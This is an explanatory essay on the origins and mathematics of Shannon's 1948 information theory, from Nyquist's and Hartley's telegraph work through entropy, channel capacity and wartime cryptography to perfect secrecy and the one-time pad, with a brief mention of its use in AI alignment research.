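# Shannon's 1948 theory of information: its precursors, its proofs, and its use as a model for defining agency and values

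## The problem Shannon solved and the ideas needed to follow it

Information theory is the mathematics of measuring, compressing and transmitting information. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, founded the subject with *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). Researchers have since used its tools in statistics, machine learning, cryptography and biology, as Pinkard and Waller note in *A visual introduction to information theory* (2022).

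The problem Shannon solved came from the telephone business. Telephone companies had wires carrying speech, telegrams and pictures, and they wanted to know how much each wire could carry and how well. *A History of the Theory of Information* (Cherry, 1951) traces how the growth of telegraphy and telephony created a need for "economy" in signals, and how engineers responded with various schemes for compressing them. These schemes were hard to compare without a common unit. Words per minute is a sensible measure for a telegraph, but it doesn't apply to a photograph. Engineers also couldn't tell whether a much better scheme was possible or whether a wire was already carrying nearly as much as it could.

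### Sources, channels and codes

Shannon described every communication system with the same few parts. A *source* produces messages. A transmitter turns each message into a signal, a *channel* carries the signal, and a receiver turns it back into a message for whoever is at the other end.

Shannon modelled the source as a random process that produces one symbol after another, with known probabilities that may depend on the symbols before. A person dictating a telegram presumably knows what they want to say, but the engineer who designs the line doesn't, and has to build it for every message that might come. The engineer therefore cares about which messages are possible and how often each one occurs. Morse code already made some use of these frequencies by giving E, the most common letter in English, a single dot, and rare letters such as Q and Z longer sequences.

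The channel is the medium between sender and receiver. Shannon's examples include a pair of wires, a coaxial cable, a band of radio frequencies and a beam of light. The mathematics doesn't depend on the physical material, and in the simplest case a table of the probability of each output for each input describes the channel completely. The table needs probabilities because of *noise*, which means unpredictable changes to the signal on the way. Shannon distinguished noise from distortion, which changes a given signal in the same way every time. A receiver can undo distortion if no two signals come out alike. It can't undo static on a line this way, because it has no record of which symbols the static changed.

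*Bandwidth* is the width of the range of frequencies that a channel lets through. Any signal is a sum of regular waves of different frequencies, and a signal that changes quickly needs a wider range of them. For a telephone conversation, the Bell network needed frequencies from about 200 to 3,200 hertz (cycles per second), a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz. Telegraphy needed less than this, and television some 2,000 times more. Ralph Hartley, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, had shown in *Transmission of Information* (1928) that the amount of information a limited range of frequencies can carry is proportional to its width multiplied by the time available. On a noisy line, the amount that gets through also depends on factors other than bandwidth.

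A *code* is a rule for turning messages into the symbols sent, and back again. The term does not imply secrecy here. A code can shorten messages, as Morse code does by using a single dot for E, or protect them from errors by adding extra symbols. The crudest way to protect a message is to send everything three times. The two aims conflict because the extra symbols make messages longer.

### Counting choices

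Hartley called information, in its everyday use, "a very elastic term" (quoted in Information Philosopher's *Ralph Hartley*). He and Shannon both made the term more precise by counting the messages the sender might have chosen.

Two punched cards should hold twice as much information as one, but the number of ways to punch them is the square of the number for one card. Taking the logarithm of the count fixes this, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The base-2 logarithm of a number is how many times it must be halved to get down to 1. If the possibilities are equally likely, it is also how many yes-or-no questions it takes to single one out. Identifying one of 32 equally likely symbols sent by a teletype machine takes log₂ 32 = 5 questions. Two symbols in a row allow 1,024 possibilities, and log₂ 1,024 = 10, which is twice the value for one symbol.

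The unit of information is the *bit*, a word Shannon took from the statistician J. W. Tukey. One bit is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely things happened. Computer engineers also use "bit" for a binary digit, a place that holds a 0 or a 1. A binary digit carries less than one bit of information on average when 0 and 1 are not equally likely. Pinkard and Waller compare the binary digit to a one-litre bottle, which may contain only half a litre of water.

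### Entropy, and a coin that lands heads 11 per cent of the time

When some outcomes are likelier than others, a rare one carries more information than a common one, because it rules out more of what might have happened. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits. The *entropy* of a source is the average of this quantity over everything it might produce, with each outcome weighted by how often it occurs:

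H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x)) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here X stands for the uncertain thing, x for each value it can take, and Σ for a sum over all the values. Shannon chose this formula mainly for what he could prove with it. It also behaves as a measure of uncertainty should, since it is zero when one outcome is certain and, for n possible outcomes, reaches its maximum of log₂ n when all are equally likely. Entropy depends only on the probabilities, so a fair coin toss has the same entropy whether it decides who pays for lunch or who wins an election.

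For a fair coin, heads and tails each carry log₂ 2 = 1 bit, and the average is 1 bit.

Now take a coin that lands heads 11 per cent of the time. Heads is a surprise and carries log₂(1/0.11) = 3.18 bits. Tails is nearly what everyone expected and carries log₂(1/0.89) = 0.17 bits. The average is

H = 0.11 × 3.18 + 0.89 × 0.17 = 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50 bits.

(To four places it is 0.4999.) The rare outcome supplies most of the entropy even though it comes up about one time in nine.

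Half a bit may look like a bookkeeping fiction, since nobody can write down half a binary digit. A code that handles several flips at once makes it concrete. Suppose someone has to record a long run of flips of this coin. Writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails costs one digit per flip. Taking the flips two at a time, they could use this code instead:

| Two flips | Probability | Codeword |
|---|---|---|
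| tails, tails | 0.7921 | 0 |
| tails, heads | 0.0979 | 10 |
| heads, tails | 0.0979 | 110 |
| heads, heads | 0.0121 | 111 |

No codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader can split a long string of digits into codewords without any marks between them. The average length is 1.32 digits per pair, or 0.66 per flip. The best code for groups of three averages 0.55 digits per flip. Longer groups come closer to 0.50, and anyone with the codebook can still recover every flip in order.

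### Equivocation and mutual information

Entropy measures the uncertainty in a single variable. For a channel, we also need to measure how much knowing the output reduces our uncertainty about the input.

Suppose someone flips a fair coin and sends the result to a receiver over a noisy line that reverses it 11 per cent of the time. The receiver therefore gets the correct result 89 per cent of the time. How much information gets through?

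Errors do damage because the receiver doesn't know which symbols are wrong, so we can't find the answer by subtracting the share of errors from one bit, which would give 0.89 bits. If the copy were wrong half the time, the same subtraction would give half a bit, but the receiver would learn nothing. Chen (2016), in *A Brief Introduction to Shannon's Information Theory*, points out that the receiver might as well flip a coin and ignore the line. A copy that is wrong every time is as good as a perfect one, since the receiver only has to reverse it.

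Shannon therefore subtracted the uncertainty that remains. He called it the *equivocation*; the usual name today is conditional entropy. Write X for what was sent and Y for what came out. Then

H(X|Y) = −Σ p(x, y) log₂ p(x|y)

where p(x, y) is the probability that x went in and y came out, p(x|y) is the probability that x went in for a receiver who has seen y, and the sum runs over all pairs. If Y is a perfect copy of X, the equivocation is zero. If the two have nothing to do with each other, it equals H(X), and the receiver is as uncertain as before.

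In the example, a receiver who sees heads knows that the original was heads with probability 0.89 and tails with probability 0.11. That is the same uncertainty as one flip of the 11 per cent coin, or 0.50 bits. Seeing tails leaves the same amount, so the equivocation is 0.50 bits.

Shannon also imagined an observer who can see both ends of the line and tells the receiver where the errors are, so that the receiver can correct them all. The observer's list marks each flip as right or wrong. Because 11 per cent are wrong, the list is a record of the 11 per cent coin, and sending it takes half a bit per flip. This is the equivocation, the amount of extra information the receiver needs to correct the errors.

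*Mutual information* is what remains of the entropy after this subtraction:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

The original coin has an entropy of 1 bit and the equivocation is 0.50 bits, so the mutual information between the coin and its noisy copy is 0.50 bits. The amounts of information lost and kept happen to be equal at an error rate of 11 per cent. At 5 per cent, the equivocation would be 0.29 bits and the mutual information 0.71 bits.

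The same quantity, I(X;Y), also equals H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair. The coin and its copy each have an entropy of 1 bit, and the pair has an entropy of 1.50 bits, so I(X;Y) is again 1 + 1 − 1.50 = 0.50 bits. Swapping X and Y doesn't change the result, so the copy carries as much information about the coin as the coin does about the copy.

Mutual information is zero exactly when two variables are independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't change the probabilities of the other. Correlation, the more familiar measure of dependence, can be zero even when the variables are dependent, because it detects only straight-line relationships. For example, if X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and Y is the square of X, their correlation is zero, but X determines Y and their mutual information is 0.92 bits.

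### The two results

Shannon's two main results show that these quantities limit what any engineer can build. The first, on compression, is that codes can bring the average number of binary digits per symbol arbitrarily close to the entropy of the source, but never below it. The second, on noise, concerns a channel's capacity, which is the largest mutual information between its input and its output over all ways of choosing the input. Codes can send information at any rate below the capacity with arbitrarily rare errors, but at any rate above it some uncertainty about the message must remain.

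*An Introductory Review of Information Theory in the Context of Computational Neuroscience* (2011) gives the capacity of a line that flips each binary digit with probability p as 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits per digit, which is 1 minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. At 11 per cent errors, the capacity is half a bit per digit. If a telephone company sends 1,000 digits a second down such a line, about 110 will arrive wrong, but it can still deliver close to 500 bits a second with hardly any errors in the decoded message. A coin that lands heads 11 per cent of the time, tossed 1,000 times a second, produces just under 500 bits a second, so the line can only just carry a full record of the tosses. A picture or telegram that produced 500 bits a second would need the same capacity.

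Some researchers in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, cite Shannon's theory because it gave the vague everyday word "information" a mathematical definition that has held up. In *Why Agent Foundations?*, John Wentworth uses mutual information as his example of a definition that keeps working even when an adversary searches hard for gaps in it. He wants equally robust definitions of agency and human values.

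## Nyquist and Hartley measure the telegraph and the telephone, 1924 to 1928

Telegraph companies could get more messages down a wire either by using a shorter code or by sending the pulses of current faster. Morse code had already shortened messages by giving common letters short signals, but nobody knew how much shorter a code could be.

The cable itself limited how fast a telegraph could send. A long cable stores electric charge and releases it gradually, so a sharp pulse at one end comes out at the other as a drawn-out swell, and pulses sent too close together merge. Hartley printed recorder traces of the same sequence of pulses sent through artificial cables of three lengths. A reader can recover the sequence easily from the first trace and with some care from the second, but not from the third. Lord Kelvin had found in the 1850s that the blurring depends on the cable's total resistance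 multiplied by its total capacity to store charge. Both are proportional to length, so a cable twice as long allows only a quarter of the speed.

By the 1920s engineers were also sending several telephone calls over one pair of wires by *modulation*. Each voice varies the strength of a high-frequency wave, the carrier, which moves the call to its own part of the frequency range. The modulated wave occupies a band on each side of the carrier frequency, and each of these sidebands is as wide as the original signal. Some engineers hoped to save bandwidth by varying the carrier's frequency slightly instead of its strength, but John Carson, of the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), showed in 1922 that this needs at least as much. Suppressing one sideband halves the bandwidth, because each holds the whole message, but the other is still as wide as the original signal.

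### More values of current

Harry Nyquist (1924), in *Certain Factors Affecting Telegraph Speed*, worked out what a telegraph company would gain by using more than two values of current. He divided a telegraph signal into short intervals of equal length, which he called signal elements. The letter A in Morse code takes five elements, with one for the dot, one for the space and three for the dash. On an ordinary land line, the current in each element was either on or off. Submarine cables used three values (positive, negative and none), and more were possible in principle.

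Suppose every character takes n signal elements and each element can have any of m current values. The code then has mⁿ possible characters. Nyquist treated two codes as equivalent if they offer the same number of characters, so he held mⁿ fixed, which fixes n log m as well. A code with more current values therefore needs fewer elements per character, in proportion to 1/log m. If the line carries a fixed number of elements a second, the number of characters it carries rises in proportion to log m:

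W = K log m

W is the "speed of transmission of intelligence", where intelligence has its old sense of news, and K is a constant that depends on how many elements the line carries a second. Nyquist set the speed with two values at 100 and calculated the rest:

| Current values | Relative speed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100 |
| 3 | 158 |
| 4 | 200 |
| 5 | 230 |
| 8 | 300 |
| 16 | 400 |

A telegraph that uses eight current values is three times as fast as one that uses two, because log₂ 8 = 3. Each doubling of the number of values brings a smaller proportional gain. Going from two to four doubles the speed, but going from eight to sixteen raises it by only a third.

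Nyquist also noticed that a character is a poor unit for comparing codes. A code with three current values and three elements per character sends characters 5/3 = 1.67 times as fast as a code with two values and five elements, but his formula gives only 1.58. The first code has 27 possible characters and the second has 32, so each character carries slightly less information in the first code (4.75 bits, in modern units) than in the second (5 bits).

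The formula holds exactly only when all characters are equally long, as they are in printing telegraphs. Morse characters vary in length, so Nyquist calculated an average using letter frequencies from Parker Hitt's army manual on solving ciphers. He found that Continental Morse uses 8.45 signal elements per letter, including spaces. He then constructed an "ideal" code by listing the 26 shortest signals he could form and assigning the shorter ones to the more common letters. This code averages 6.14 elements per letter. Continental Morse needs more because operators read it by ear. To help them tell a dot from a dash, it makes the dash three units long and doesn't use marks of two or four units, which a recording machine could distinguish. The three-valued Morse code on submarine cables, which operators read from a recorder's trace, averages 3.77 elements per letter, close to the 3.63 of Nyquist's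 ideal code for three values.

In the paper, Nyquist also criticized a rival system proposed by George Squier, which would send a space, a dot and a dash as half-waves of alternating current with heights of 1, 2 and 3 units. Nyquist subtracted a steady alternating current of height 2 from this signal. The remainder had heights of −1, 0 and 1 and still contained the whole message. The steady part conveys nothing, since the receiver can predict its value at every moment and could generate it locally, but it uses 40 of every 60 volts on the cable. In Shannon's measure, too, an outcome that is certain carries no information.

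Nyquist did not expect companies to use sixteen current values. The power on a line is limited, so adding values means spacing them closer together. Interference may raise one value and lower the next, and the receiver must still tell them apart. Circuits with four values already suffered more from interference and line fluctuations than circuits with two. He thought the prospects for using more values on ordinary land lines were poor, but he had no formula for how many values a given line could support.

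### How many pulses a second

Nyquist's 1924 formula compares codes at a fixed rate of signal elements. In *Certain Topics in Telegraph Transmission Theory* (1928), he found the highest rate that a given bandwidth allows.

If a sender repeats a message of N signal elements forever, and each repetition lasts T seconds, the signal is a sum of sine waves with frequencies of 1/T, 2/T, 3/T and so on. Assuming repetition doesn't limit the argument, because the message can be as long as a year. The receiver has to find N unknown numbers, the strengths of the elements. Each wave supplies two numbers, its height and its timing, so the receiver needs about N/2 waves. With fewer, there would be more unknowns than equations, and some different messages would look the same.

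A line that carries the lowest N/2 waves must pass frequencies up to N/(2T) hertz. It delivers N elements in T seconds, or N/T elements a second, which is twice the highest frequency in hertz. A line that passes all frequencies up to B hertz can therefore carry at most 2B independent pulses a second.

Nyquist gives an example with ten elements whose strengths are 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. The first five waves determine all ten strengths. The higher waves would give the pulses sharper corners, but they only repeat information the receiver already has. The argument does not depend on the number of current values, so the limit is the same for two values as for twenty.

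A line this narrow spreads every pulse over its neighbours. Nyquist showed that the spreading causes no interference if the receiver samples the signal only at the middle of each time unit and the line has the right frequency response. If the line passes all frequencies up to B equally and none above B, each pulse arrives as a ripple that crosses zero every 1/(2B) seconds on either side of its peak, exactly when the receiver samples the other pulses. He described this as a theoretical limit that engineers could approach but not reach.

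Modulating a carrier and sending both sidebands takes up twice the bandwidth of the original signal, which halves the rate at which a given band can carry a message. Nyquist discussed two ways to restore the full rate of 2B. One is to suppress a sideband. The other is to send two carriers of the same frequency a quarter of a cycle apart, each with its own message, and separate them at the receiver. The limit therefore depends on the width of the band and not on where it lies.

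In Germany, Karl Küpfmüller had approached the same relation in 1924 by calculating how long a current takes to build up at a filter's output after someone switches it on at the input. He found that this time is inversely proportional to the filter's bandwidth. If the band is half as wide, each pulse takes twice as long to build up, so the sender has to space the pulses twice as far apart.

### Hartley's measure

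Nyquist's two papers are about telegraphs. Hartley wanted a measure of information that would also cover speech, pictures and television, and he presented one to a congress of telegraph and telephone engineers at Lake Como in September 1927.

Hartley described all communication as selection. The sender picks one symbol after another from a stock that both parties know, and each choice rules out the alternatives. In the sentence "Apples are red", the first word rules out other fruit and the last rules out other colours, but the size of the apples remains unspecified. The amount of information should then depend on how many sequences the sender could have chosen.

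For people, that number varies with whom they are talking to. Two people without a common language have hardly any symbols available to them. Hartley therefore removed what he called the "psychological factors". He imagined a cable operator who sets a key to one of three positions, and beside the operator a machine that sets the key according to which of three pockets a ball rolls into. A trained telegraphist would call the machine's output unintelligible, but the cable handles both sequences in the same way, and someone who doesn't know Morse code could read off the key positions equally well from either. Hartley concluded that engineers should ignore interpretation, treat every selection as arbitrary, and ask only whether the receiver can tell which symbol the sender chose. (Shannon set meaning aside too, but kept the probabilities.)

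If each selection offers s symbols, n selections allow sⁿ sequences. Hartley rejected sⁿ itself as the measure, because each new selection would add more than the one before. He admitted that conversation sometimes works like this: a "yes" at the end of a long negotiation can matter more than everything said earlier. A telegraph line, though, finds one ten-word message no harder to carry than the last. As with the punched cards, the measure should grow in proportion to n, so he wrote H = Kn, where K depends on s, and then required that two systems with equal numbers of possible sequences carry equal amounts of information. If s₁ to the power n₁ equals s₂ to the power n₂, then K₁n₁ must equal K₂n₂. This holds in general only if K is proportional to log s, which gives

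H = n log s

The result doesn't depend on how one groups the symbols. A character in the Baudot printing telegraph carries the same amount of information whether one counts it as five on-off selections or as one choice among 32.

To apply this to speech, Hartley treated a smooth curve as a staircase with a finite number of steps and possible heights. Engineers could also compare a photograph with a telegram by dividing the photograph into a grid of small squares. Its information is the number of squares multiplied by the logarithm of the number of shades a viewer can distinguish. For example, a picture of 10,000 squares in 16 shades contains 40,000 bits. Hartley estimated that avoiding objectionable flicker takes at least about 16 pictures a second, so television at this quality needs 640,000 bits a second. If each pulse carries the shade of one square, Nyquist's limit gives a bandwidth of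 80,000 hertz, about the same as 27 telephone lines.

Hartley used a scaling argument to derive his law that information is proportional to bandwidth multiplied by time. The parts of a circuit that store energy blur the signal. If an engineer halves every inductance and capacitance in a system and leaves the resistances alone, every current rises and dies away twice as fast. The sender can then make selections twice as fast with the same overlap between them. The highest frequency the system passes also doubles, so rate and bandwidth rise together. Similarly, playing a recorded message at double speed takes half the time and twice the bandwidth. Hartley claimed only proportionality and didn't give the figure of 2B.

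### A line of 3,000 hertz with no noise

Together, the results of Nyquist and Hartley give a rate for any line, although none of these three papers contains the combined formula:

rate = 2B log₂ m bits a second

A telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz can carry 6,000 pulses a second. With eight current values, each pulse carries 3 bits, so the line carries 18,000 bits a second, or 3,600 teletype characters.

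With 1,024 values the same line carries 60,000 bits a second, and with about a million values it carries 120,000. If the sender has a one-volt range, the million values lie about a millionth of a volt apart, but the receiver can distinguish them on a line without interference. On such a line, a single pulse could carry a whole book. The sender could write the book as a string of binary digits, read the string as a fraction between 0 and 1, and apply exactly that fraction of a volt.

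Hartley analysed one circuit in which using more voltage values does not raise the rate of transmission. The operator changes the voltage across a resistance and a capacitor in series, and each change causes a rush of current that decays at a rate α. The receiver reads the current at each new change, while current from earlier changes is still flowing. With s possible voltages, the interference is worst when every earlier change was the largest possible, s − 1 steps. The leftover current then adds up to (s − 1)/(e^(ατ) − 1) times the current from a single step, where τ is the time between changes. The receiver begins to confuse neighbouring values when this ratio reaches 1, at τ = (ln s)/α. If α is 100 per second, two values need 6.9 milliseconds between changes and eight values need 20.8. Eight values carry three times as much information per change but take three times as long, so the rate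 stays the same.

In this circuit, overlapping pulses limit the number of values. On Nyquist's ideal line, the pulses don't overlap at the moments when the signal is read, so only outside interference limits that number. Hartley had assumed there was no such interference. He saw that an exactly defined curve would contain infinite information, and replied that no sender controls a voltage exactly, but his formula treats s, the number of values, as something the engineer already knows.

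Nyquist came closer in 1928 with the rule that interference must stay below half the gap between neighbouring values. If the line allows voltages from −0.7 to 0.7 and interference always stays below 0.1 volt, eight values fit. The rule works for interference with a known maximum. Random noise is usually small but has no fixed maximum, so no gap is completely safe. As late as December 1948, *Evaluation of transmission efficiency according to Hartley's expression of information content* had to extend Hartley's law to account for the ratio of signal to noise.

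Hartley's formula also ignores unequal probabilities. It assigns one bit to every flip of the coin that lands heads 11 per cent of the time, although half a bit per flip is enough on average. He knew that letters differ in frequency, but he treated this as a restriction on how often an operator may choose the longer signals. He also knew that each word in a sentence narrows the choice of the next, but he dismissed this as a limitation "of interpretation only", since the line could carry any other sequence just as well. By excluding psychology, he had also excluded the statistics of the language. Nyquist had remarked in 1924 that a formula for codes with characters of unequal length would need an assumption about how often each character occurs, but he did not pursue the idea.

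Neither Nyquist nor Hartley proved a theorem about codes. Nyquist could show that his ideal code sends 38 per cent more letters than Continental Morse with the same number of signal elements, but he built it by rules he chose himself, and he couldn't tell how much a better code might save.

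## Telephone engineering and cryptography during the war, 1928 to 1945

Noise on a line limits how many current values a receiver can tell apart. In 1928, two papers in the *Physical Review* showed that every line has some noise.

John B. Johnson, a physicist at Bell Laboratories, connected resistors to a sensitive amplifier and found a small, irregular voltage across each one, although nothing was driving a current through it. Heat keeps the electrons in any conductor moving at random, and their motion produces the voltage. Johnson tried metals, carbon and salt solutions, and found that whatever the material, the voltage depended only on the resistance, the temperature and the range of frequencies he measured.

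Nyquist derived the amount from thermodynamics. He imagined two equal resistors at the same temperature, joined by a long line that loses no energy. Each sends power to the other, and the two amounts must be equal, or one resistor would grow hotter at the other's expense. If the line has length l and waves travel along it at speed v, it holds 2lB/v standing waves within a band of B hertz. Each wave has an average energy of kT, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree. Half of this energy travels in each direction and takes l/v seconds to arrive, so each resistor receives

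noise power = kTB watts

For a telephone band of 3,000 hertz at room temperature, this noise power is about 10⁻¹⁷ watts. Across a resistance of 600 ohms, the noise is typically 0.17 millionths of a volt, which is enough to prevent a line from carrying a whole book in one pulse. If each pulse could take one of a million values spread evenly over one volt, this noise alone would push about one pulse in 300 past the halfway point to the next value. With ten million values, the receiver would misread most pulses. Real lines are noisier because amplifiers and neighbouring circuits add their own noise.

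### Spending bandwidth to reduce noise

After Carson showed that frequency modulation saves no bandwidth, most engineers lost interest in it. In 1936 Edwin Armstrong, a radio inventor at Columbia University, published a system that deliberately used more bandwidth than necessary by swinging the carrier's frequency over a wide range. American stations later adopted a swing of up to 75,000 hertz on either side of the carrier to send sound with frequencies only up to 15,000 hertz.

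Noise changes the height of the carrier wave and slightly shifts its timing. An FM receiver removes the change in height by cutting every wave to the same height. The timing shift causes an error in the frequency, but its size doesn't depend on how far the station swings the carrier's frequency. Doubling the swing therefore makes the programme twice as strong relative to the noise, and takes up roughly twice the bandwidth. This works only while the carrier is much stronger than the noise. Below a certain strength, the receiver loses the programme.

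By Hartley's law, a channel this wide could have carried several programmes. Armstrong used it to transmit one programme with less noise, and Hartley's formula had no term for this reduction in noise.

Alec Reeves, an engineer at the Paris laboratory of International Telephone and Telegraph, found another way to make this trade. In *pulse-code modulation*, which he patented in France in 1938, the transmitter measures the height of the speech wave at regular intervals, rounds it to the nearest of a fixed set of levels, and sends that level's number in binary. If it measures the wave 8,000 times a second, slightly more than Nyquist's limit requires for a telephone voice, and uses 128 levels, each measurement takes seven digits. The line then carries 56,000 pulses a second and needs a bandwidth of at least 28,000 hertz, about nine times that of an ordinary call.

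Each amplifier on an ordinary long-distance line amplifies the accumulated noise along with the speech. A pulse-code repeater only has to detect whether a pulse is present and, if so, send a new one. If the noise is rarely large enough to cause a detection error, a call can pass through a hundred repeaters and come out almost as clean as from the first. The rounding error remains, but every extra digit halves it. Going from seven digits to fourteen doubles the bandwidth and makes the rounding error 128 times smaller, while doubling the swing in frequency modulation only halves the noise.

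Bell engineers took up the system during the war. Shannon later wrote a paper with his colleagues Barney Oliver and John Pierce on its advantages in accuracy and reliability, as Nautilus' *How Information Got Re-Invented* recounts. By then, engineers knew two ways of exchanging bandwidth for quality, one far more efficient than the other, but they could not calculate the best possible exchange.

### Shannon's letter to Vannevar Bush

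Shannon's earliest known statement of the general problem is in a letter he wrote to Vannevar Bush on 16 February 1939. He was then a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he had operated Bush's mechanical computer. He told Bush that he had been working now and then on what telephony, radio, television and telegraphy have in common. In each, a transmitter T turns a message f₁(t) into a signal F(t), and a receiver R turns the signal into a copy f₂(t), ideally identical to the message.

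Shannon was trying to prove that, for a given message and distortion, no choice of transmitter and receiver can reduce the product of bandwidth and transmission time below a certain amount. A proof would have turned Hartley's law from a statement about existing systems into a limit on all possible ones. The conjecture did not account for noise or power, although a sender on a quiet line can save bandwidth by using more current values. The letter also describes messages only as functions of time, without assigning them probabilities.

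In a 1982 conversation published in Price (1984), Shannon said that he first modelled information as a random process in 1940. He had read Hartley's paper several years earlier, probably at the University of Michigan, and called it an important influence on his life.

Shannon joined Bell Laboratories in 1941. His war work included secret communication and fire control, the aiming of anti-aircraft guns. A gun director has to estimate an aircraft's path from inaccurate tracking data, and an essay Shannon wrote with Ralph Blackman and Hendrik Bode treated this as a case of separating a signal from noise, as *Claude Shannon* notes.

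### SIGSALY

Before 1943, calls between Washington and London went through a scrambler that divided the voice into frequency bands, then inverted and rearranged them. Anyone with suitable equipment could unscramble the calls, and German engineers in the Netherlands listened to many of them. Bell Laboratories built a replacement, later known as SIGSALY, which entered service in July 1943. Each terminal filled about 40 racks and weighed about 50 tons.

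SIGSALY used a device called a vocoder to measure the voice's pitch and its strength in ten frequency bands 50 times a second, and sent these measurements instead of the speech wave. It rounded each strength to one of six levels, numbered 0 to 5, and described the pitch with two more numbers from the same range. The resulting 12 streams of 50 numbers a second carried about 1,550 bits a second in total. Seven-digit pulse-code modulation would have needed 56,000 bits a second for the same voice.

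The sender took each number, added a random key number from 0 to 5, and subtracted 6 if the total was more than 5. For instance, a level of 4 and a key of 5 made 9, so the machine sent 3. The receiver subtracted the key, which gave −2, and added 6 to recover the 4. Engineers obtained the key from the electrical noise of mercury-vapour tubes and pressed it on pairs of phonograph records, one for each end of the line. A pair lasted about 12 minutes, and the operators destroyed it after use.

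*Profile of Claude Shannon* (Liversidge, 1987) credits the system to a theorem of Shannon's and calls its code unbreakable to this day. The system adds a random key that is never reused, a principle that Gilbert Vernam, an engineer at AT&T, had already described for the telegraph in 1926. Shannon's proof shows why such a code can't be broken and what any other system needs to be equally secure.

### A cipher and the keys that were not chosen

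Shannon gave the proof in *A Mathematical Theory of Cryptography*, a confidential memorandum dated 1 September 1945. Its circulation list included Nyquist, Hartley, Bode and Pierce. Four years later Bell published a declassified and revised version, *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, in which Shannon could refer readers to his 1948 paper for the underlying theory.

Shannon defined a cipher as a family of transformations. Each key i has a probability and picks out one transformation Tᵢ, which turns a message M into a cryptogram E:

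E = TᵢM

Each transformation must be reversible, so that someone with the key can recover M. In a *simple substitution* cipher, for example, the key is a rearrangement of the alphabet that gives each letter a fixed substitute. There are 26! possible keys (26 × 25 × 24 and so on down to 1), or about 4 × 10²⁶.

Shannon defined a cipher as the set of transformations given by all its possible keys, although only one is used for any given message. He argued that the keys that might have been chosen matter as much to the enemy as the real one, and compared them to threats in chess that no player carries out. A cipher with only one possible key offers no secrecy, because the enemy can reverse it just as the intended receiver does.

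Shannon assumed that the enemy knows the whole family of enciphering transformations and the probability of each key, and lacks only the key itself. This is pessimistic but realistic, because over a long war the enemy will capture equipment, take prisoners and run spies. The assumption also covers cases where the enemy doesn't know which of three types of cipher is in use, since the choice of type can count as part of the key.

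Before intercepting anything, the enemy assigns a probability to every possible message. Afterwards they can calculate new probabilities, which contain everything they have learned. Shannon summarised these in one number, the equivocation, which here measures the enemy's remaining uncertainty about the message or the key. The key affects the enemy much as noise affects the receiver on a telephone line, except that the sender adds the key deliberately and the intended receiver can remove it.

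Shannon's example is a Caesar cipher, which moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet and so has 26 keys. He picked a random point in a book, which fell in the middle of the word "increases", and enciphered the text from there. One can decipher the result in all 26 ways and weigh each by how common its letter sequence is in English. After three letters, four candidates were still fairly likely. After four letters, two remained, with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.43, and the fifth letter decided between them. The table gives his figures in bits, next to the predictions of the general model described below.

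| Letters intercepted | Uncertainty in the example | Predicted uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

One objection is that nobody knows the enemy's probabilities. Shannon conceded in the 1949 version that these would mean almost nothing for a message between Martian invaders, and that a real codebreaker might only sort messages into reasonable, unlikely and unreasonable ones. He answered that only extreme errors in the probabilities matter much, because the theory works with logarithms of very large numbers. Perfect secrecy avoids the problem because Shannon required it to hold whatever the probabilities are.

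### Perfect secrecy

A cipher has *perfect secrecy* if seeing the cryptogram leaves the probability of every message exactly as it was. Write P(M|E) for the probability of message M given cryptogram E. The definition requires P(M|E) = P(M) for every M and E. By Bayes' theorem,

P(M|E) = P(M) × P(E|M) / P(E)

so the condition is the same as P(E|M) = P(E). Every message must be equally likely to produce a given cryptogram. In the terms of information theory, the mutual information between message and cryptogram is zero.

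Shannon wrote that a purist might object, because the enemy still learns that someone sent a message. The sender can hide this by including a blank among the possible messages, then enciphering and sending it whenever there is nothing to say.

He then showed by counting that perfect secrecy needs at least as many keys as messages. If there are n possible messages, each key must turn them into n different cryptograms, or the receiver couldn't tell which message was sent. Each of these cryptograms has some chance of occurring, so under perfect secrecy every message must be able to produce all n of them. A key turns a given message into only one cryptogram, so producing all n from the same message takes at least n keys.

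Two keys are enough to send "yes" or "no" secretly. Under key A, 0 means yes and 1 means no, and key B reverses them. If the two keys are equally likely, an enemy who intercepts a 1 learns nothing about which answer was sent.

The bound can also be stated in entropies, with H(K) for the entropy of the key. Someone who has the cryptogram and the key knows the message, so the enemy can't be more uncertain about the message than about the key: H(M|E) ≤ H(K|E). Seeing the cryptogram can't increase the average uncertainty about the key, so H(K|E) ≤ H(K). Under perfect secrecy the cryptogram says nothing about the message, so H(M|E) = H(M). Putting these together,

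H(M) ≤ H(K)

The key must have at least as much entropy as the message.

Vernam's system meets this bound. It is now called the *one-time pad*, after the paper pads on which agents carried their keys. The sender numbers the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25 and adds a random key letter to each letter of the message, subtracting 26 when the total is above 25. If the enemy intercepts QXBMWF, the key QEIMUV gives the message ATTACK, while ZTIEFB gives RETIRE. Each of the 308,915,776 possible six-letter keys is equally likely and gives a different message, so the cryptogram fits every six-letter message equally well, and more computing power doesn't help the enemy find the right one.

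The guarantee depends on using each key only once. If the sender uses the same key for two messages, the enemy can subtract one cryptogram from the other. The key cancels, leaving the difference between the two English messages.

The counting argument requires a key as long as the longest run of letters the sender might send, whatever the language. Shannon also showed that a sender who knows the statistics of the messages can use less key by compressing them first. Compression shortens a record of 1,000 flips of the coin that lands heads 11 per cent of the time to about 500 binary digits, so it needs about 500 digits of key instead of 1,000. SIGSALY's vocoder saved key in a similar way, but by discarding detail in the voice.

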